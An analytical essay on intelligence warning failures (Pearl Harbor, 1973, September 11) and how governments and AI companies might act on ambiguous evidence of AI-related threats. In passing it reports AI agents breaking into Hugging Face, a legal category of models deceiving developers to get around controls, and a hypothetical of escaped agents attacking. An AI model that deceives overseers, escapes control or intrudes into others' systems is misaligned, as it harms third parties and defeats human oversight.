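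Betts doubts that reorganizing intelligence can solve the problem, because fixing one kind of failure tends to cause another. For example, a US Senate committee criticized leaders for habitually reading the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis, which had contributed to an intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. But the failure before the October 1973 war happened largely because officials trusted finished analysis that made war look unlikely and disregarded raw signs of an attack.

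Another popular cure is to have several advisers argue competing views in front of the leader. A leader who is not an expert must then choose between experts who disagree, and giving each side equal resources strengthens the wrong arguments along with the right ones. Hearing the debate also takes time that leaders don't have. Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he could not read every analysis relevant to his work. A third cure came from a 2005 commission on the Iraq weapons failure, which recommended more centers where analysts from different agencies would work together. According to Dujmovic's (2007) review of Betts's later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts objected that such centers reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information.

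Israel's experience after the 1973 war supports him. Reformers proposed a new intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit, among other changes. The United States already had a counterpart of each, and its agencies had also failed to foresee the war.

### Is failure inevitable?

The Israeli scholar Ariel Levite challenged this pessimism in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) by comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway. American commanders had excellent intelligence about the coming attack on Midway and used it well, but they had nothing comparable before Pearl Harbor. Levite concluded that scholars had blamed leaders too much for ignoring warnings that were never very good. Betts replied that warnings as good as the one before Midway are rare, so the case offers little guidance to a leader who has only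 ordinary evidence.

Dahl takes a position between the two. In his military cases, the main difficulty was persuading commanders to accept the intelligence. Admiral Chester Nimitz accepted it before Midway, but commanders before Pearl Harbor were not receptive to the idea of a carrier attack. In his terrorism cases, a lack of specific intelligence mattered about as much as inattentive leaders. Betts similarly concedes, in Dujmovic's summary, that the main intelligence failure before September 11 was "insufficient collection of unambiguous information".

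The disagreement is narrower than the word "inevitable" suggests, because Betts claims only that no reform can prevent every failure. Successes at Midway or in New York don't refute that. The cases suggest that disbelief is the bigger problem when a state prepares an attack it cannot fully hide, and that missing information is the bigger problem when the attacker is a small group. If this pattern holds for AI, companies looking for attackers among their users mostly need better evidence, while governments watching for a rival's crash program will also need leaders willing to believe that evidence.

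Jamie Sculerati, a retired air force colonel who reviewed Dahl's book, offers another explanation for the difference between the two kinds of case. Military commanders are used to deploying forces under uncertainty, so they may accept ambiguous intelligence from a source they trust. The police and prosecutors who receive warnings about terrorists have to build a case for court, so they often set ambiguous information aside. AI companies that refer users to the police face this difficulty because they are sending ambiguous evidence to people whose training and legal powers favor hard evidence. This is one reason to doubt that a referral would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

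### Waiting for an unambiguous warning

Leaders who hesitate often say that they will act once the warning is clear. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues that military plans should stop depending on clear warning. American doctrine expects warning to arrive in stages, starting with political and strategic evidence, then ambiguous signs of military preparation, and finally "unambiguous" warning in the last days before a war. At one planning session, Copple watched American officers try to define unambiguous warning for more than 90 minutes and end up disagreeing more than when they started.

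A plan that requires clear warning makes the attacker's job easier. Before October 1973, Israel expected 48 hours' notice of an Egyptian attack and planned to call up its reserves at least two days before a war. Egypt therefore didn't have to hide its army, as long as it kept the Israelis unsure until those two days had passed. It announced a call-up of reservists for its yearly exercise, then gave public notice that it had released 20,000 of them. The second announcement took little effort and was nearly impossible to check, but it was enough to keep the evidence ambiguous.

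Copple's other main case is Pearl Harbor. On November 27, 1941, the Navy warned its commanders that Japan might make an aggressive move "in any direction". Copple thinks the two senior commanders in Hawaii could have acted on this warning and other signs, but they waited for information that would remove the doubt. On the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported approaching aircraft at 7:02, about an hour before the first bombs fell. The officer who took the call assumed the planes were American bombers arriving from the mainland and did not radio them to check.

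A country that acts on ambiguous warnings will also respond to a great deal of peaceful activity. Egypt held its exercise every year, so a plan to call up Israel's reserves on that evidence would have done so every year. Russia's deployment near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 would have triggered a similar plan ten months early. Both of Copple's main cases are disasters, so they can't show how often waiting was the right choice. Her advice is sound if the first response is one a country can repeat without much strain, such as a radio call to unidentified aircraft, but not if it is a national mobilization.

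### Where did the warning break down?

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, thinks researchers learn too little from warnings because they sort them into successes and failures. She would instead rate each warning on three scales:

- **Analytical:** how accurate, clear and timely the warning was.
- **Process:** how well it traveled through the organization to the people who needed it.
- **Political:** how receptive decision-makers were, and how they responded.

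Ikani applied the scales to 23 public records from three cases: the British government's warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. She found that a warning process often did much better on one scale than on another.

The scales are useful because they point to different remedies. No manager at FBI headquarters saw the Phoenix memo about flight schools before September 11, so the warning process failed, and nobody knows whether leaders would have listened. The American warning to Ukraine in 2022 was accurate and reached President Zelensky, who did not believe it. Better communication channels might have helped with the Phoenix memo but would have made little difference in Ukraine.

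Improving one quality of a warning can worsen another. Analysts who wait for more evidence become more accurate but leave less time to act. Before Pearl Harbor, the commanders in Hawaii had orders to show the war warning to as few people as possible, to protect intelligence sources. According to Copple, Army intelligence in Hawaii never received the warning.

Ikani acknowledges that a simple verdict of success or failure makes it easier to assign blame and recommend changes. Her ratings also depend on someone deciding afterward how clear a warning was, and hindsight distorts such judgments. The scales overlap as well. Proctor (2024) lists "explicit warning" among the four functions of a warning service, meaning persuasive communication with the people who have the authority to act. If persuasion is part of the job, the warner may be partly responsible when a leader is unreceptive.

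### Can leaders recognize a lone warner who is right?

Sometimes a warning comes from one person whom most experts reject. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House before September 11, and the security consultant R. P. Eddy proposed a method for judging such people in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They studied experts whose correct predictions of disaster the authorities had ignored. One was Harry Markopolos, who repeatedly told American regulators that the financier Bernard Madoff was running a fraud.

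From these cases, Clarke and Eddy drew up a list of about two dozen factors in four groups, which they call the Cassandra coefficient, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed:

- **The warning:** for example, whether people dismiss it because such a thing has never happened before.
- **The decision-makers:** for example, whether responsibility is so widely shared that nobody feels obliged to act.
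- **The warner:** for example, whether she is a proven expert who argues from data.
- **The critics:** for example, whether they have a personal or professional stake in the warning being wrong.

They then used the list on people who were warning of future disasters. For AI they chose Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that machines much more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. (That danger would not require a human attacker.)

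The method's weakness is that Clarke and Eddy built it from warners who later proved right. Many mistaken warners are also well qualified, anxious and certain that the data support them, and their critics also have careers to protect. Suppose one lone warner in 50 is right, and 80% of those who are right score highly on the list. If 20% of the mistaken ones also score highly, a high score raises the chance that a warner is right from 2% to about 8%. If 60% of them do, the chance rises only to about 3%. Nobody knows what share of mistaken warners would score highly, because nobody has scored a fair sample of them.

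Research on intelligence agencies has a related problem. *Constructing Cassandra*, by Jones and Silberzahn, examines the CIA's failures but sets aside its successes as "nonevents". A reviewer for the CIA's own journal criticizes this omission. Without the successes for comparison, readers cannot tell which of the agency's habits caused its failures.

The list is more useful as a check on the audience. An official can use it to ask whether he is rejecting a warning only because it has no precedent or because acting on it would be somebody else's job. These are bad reasons even if the warning is wrong.

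### Easterly's AI risks council

Jen Easterly, who led the American cyber agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, wants a standing body to make decisions about AI before the evidence is complete. Her proposal for a weekly council of AI companies and intelligence officials appeared in the Oman Observer in August 2026. Members would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent signals and ask what the government should do now if it were true. After each meeting, they would produce a classified assessment of the scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the gaps in their knowledge and steps to reduce the risk.

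The assessment would go to a single White House official, who would be accountable for what happened next. That official could order further government testing, convene an emergency response or take the most serious risks to the president. Easterly thinks none of this would require a new agency or law. Her model is a partnership she ran at CISA, in which competing companies shared information about threats. CISA also used it to rehearse an AI security incident and prepare a playbook for responding to one. In her view, the partnership lacked a regular schedule and someone obliged to act on its findings.

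Making one person accountable is the best part of the plan. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that in both government and large companies, no single office has the authority to turn warnings into prevention. American work on AI security fits this description. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the executive order on AI security gives the National Security Council no role, although the council has previously coordinated policy on new technologies. The vice president's office has no formal task either, but has questioned company leaders about the security of their models.

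Betts's objections apply to the rest of the plan. Asking for the most dangerous plausible story is a form of worst-case analysis, and an official who receives 52 such stories a year may stop reacting to them. Easterly's requirement to include contrary evidence would help, as would a probability for each scenario, which she does not ask for. The companies would also have a reason to leave out their most embarrassing near misses, because they would be reporting in front of competitors and the officials who might regulate them.

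Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Easterly, but the government has set up bodies that do parts of what she wants. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities. By October it also had an AI task force. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reports that Easterly's old agency had no visible role in the project. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must rebuild its expertise before collective action on AI can work. A council would face the same problem because officials who cannot assess a company's technical claims would have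 to take its word for them.

### Do incident reports give early warning?

American states have begun to require AI companies to report incidents. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, notes that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI oversight. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and starting in January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours.

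These deadlines start too late to warn of the incident itself. California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that someone has already been harmed, such as when the theft of a model leads to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That can be an early sign of danger from an AI system, but it doesn't indicate whether a person is planning an attack.

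The law also defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so a company that bans a user for describing gun violence would probably have nothing to report under it. Companies also can't report incidents until they discover them, and OpenAI took several days to realize that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Incident reports can still serve as warnings of the next attack. If one company reports that thieves stole a model, other companies can look for the same thieves, and agencies can prepare for misuse of that model. But someone has to pass the report on quickly for this to work.

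Reports about capabilities would come earlier. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* gives the example of a developer reporting that its system can find certain flaws in old software. CISA would verify the claim, then arrange for operators of critical infrastructure to use the system to find and fix them. According to the proposal, the government had no clear channel or standard for receiving such reports. The proposal also relied partly on reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

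Incident reports between governments could help prevent false alarms. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). If escaped American AI agents carried out an attack, a quick notification might persuade China that nobody had ordered it. But to be believed, the United States would probably have to share evidence that is hard to fake, such as the agents' records, which may be secret.

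### What officials wanted in a simulated pandemic

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND, an American research organization, ran to test how officials might handle an AI emergency. The 119 participants included senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, called Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

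The participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them completely, and whether they thought governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The recommendations also depended on what participants thought would justify escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress they would give up for security. More data about the virus would not settle most of these questions. Officials who have not discussed them beforehand would have to do so during the emergency.

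Participants in the exercise rated better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. Betts would probably find this familiar, since people who have trouble deciding often ask for better warning. But disease surveillance has an advantage over surveillance for plots, because an unusual cluster of infections calls for a response whether the outbreak is deliberate, accidental or natural. The exercise is a better test of crisis management than of responding to soft evidence, since people in the scenario were already falling ill.

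### Three ways to act before anyone is sure

Leaders can decide beforehand what they will do if certain evidence appears, which avoids a long argument when time is short. CNAS (2025) recommends that American agencies prepare contingency plans for AI risk scenarios so that they can act faster. A company could similarly decide that if a model passes a particular test of biological skill, the company will postpone the release until it has added safeguards. Planning mostly takes staff time. The greater harm comes when the trigger is wrong and commits people to an unnecessary response.

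The main objection to a fixed trigger is that adversaries who know it can stay just below it or set it off on purpose. A trigger also covers only dangers that somebody thought of, and leaders can ignore it, as Israel did when it failed to call up its reserves two days ahead. Committing in advance makes most sense for steps that are easy to reverse, such as delaying a product. Committing in advance to sabotage another country's data centers would be reckless, because one misread sign could start a war.

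Leaders can use graduated responses, starting with a mild step and taking stronger ones as the evidence grows. In a hypothetical example, the authorities suspect that someone is planning to attack a water plant in the coming week. The alert rule gives the probability of an attack at which each step becomes better than the next milder one.

| Step | Cost if there is no attack | Loss averted if there is, minus the cost of the step | Best choice when the probability exceeds |
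|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the plant | $10,000 | $100 million | 0.01% |
| Post guards and run the plant manually | $1 million | $300 million | 0.5% |
| Shut the plant | $50 million | $450 million | 25% |

If shutting the plant were the only option, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 50 / (50 + 450), or 10%. But guards already avert most of the loss. Shutting the plant instead adds $49 million to the cost of a false alarm and averts only another $150 million, which raises the threshold to 49 / (49 + 150), or about 25%. Good intermediate steps therefore let leaders act earlier and make the drastic step necessary less often.

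The burden of small responses adds up, especially if the adversary keeps preparing and stopping. The main objection is that leaders may take a small step when they need a large one. Israel's measures short of a full call-up in October 1973 helped save the Golan Heights but were still far too little. Visible steps can also alarm the other side, as Stalin feared in 1941. He was wrong about Germany, but the fear would be more reasonable between two states that each suspect the other of having a secret AI program.

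**Resilience.** Organizations can also make attacks less damaging without deciding who might attack. In a letter quoted in Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that "breaches will occur". Brian Jackson of RAND makes an economic case for preparing for them in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He expects accidents and misuse to become a normal part of using AI. He argues that a country that limits the damage could overtake one that developed advanced AI first, because long-run success depends on the benefit that remains after the damage.

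Resilience doesn't require firm evidence of an attacker's intent, but organizations have to pay for it every year, even though many of them will never be attacked. The main objection is that it can't absorb every kind of harm. Jackson's argument is about futures between radical abundance and human extinction, and the individual incidents he has in mind are much less severe than a national catastrophe. Backups and rehearsals help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, but they would do much less against an engineered pandemic, and there is no obvious way to restore the balance after a rival gains a decisive lead in AI. For those dangers, governments would still have to act on uncertain evidence of what others intend.

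Because nobody can avoid surprise entirely, Bar wants intelligence agencies to prepare for it too, by developing "contingency intelligence", or methods for understanding and recovering from events they did not foresee. After an AI-enabled attack, one of the first tasks would be to establish who was responsible, and the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that investigators could easily suspect the wrong party first.
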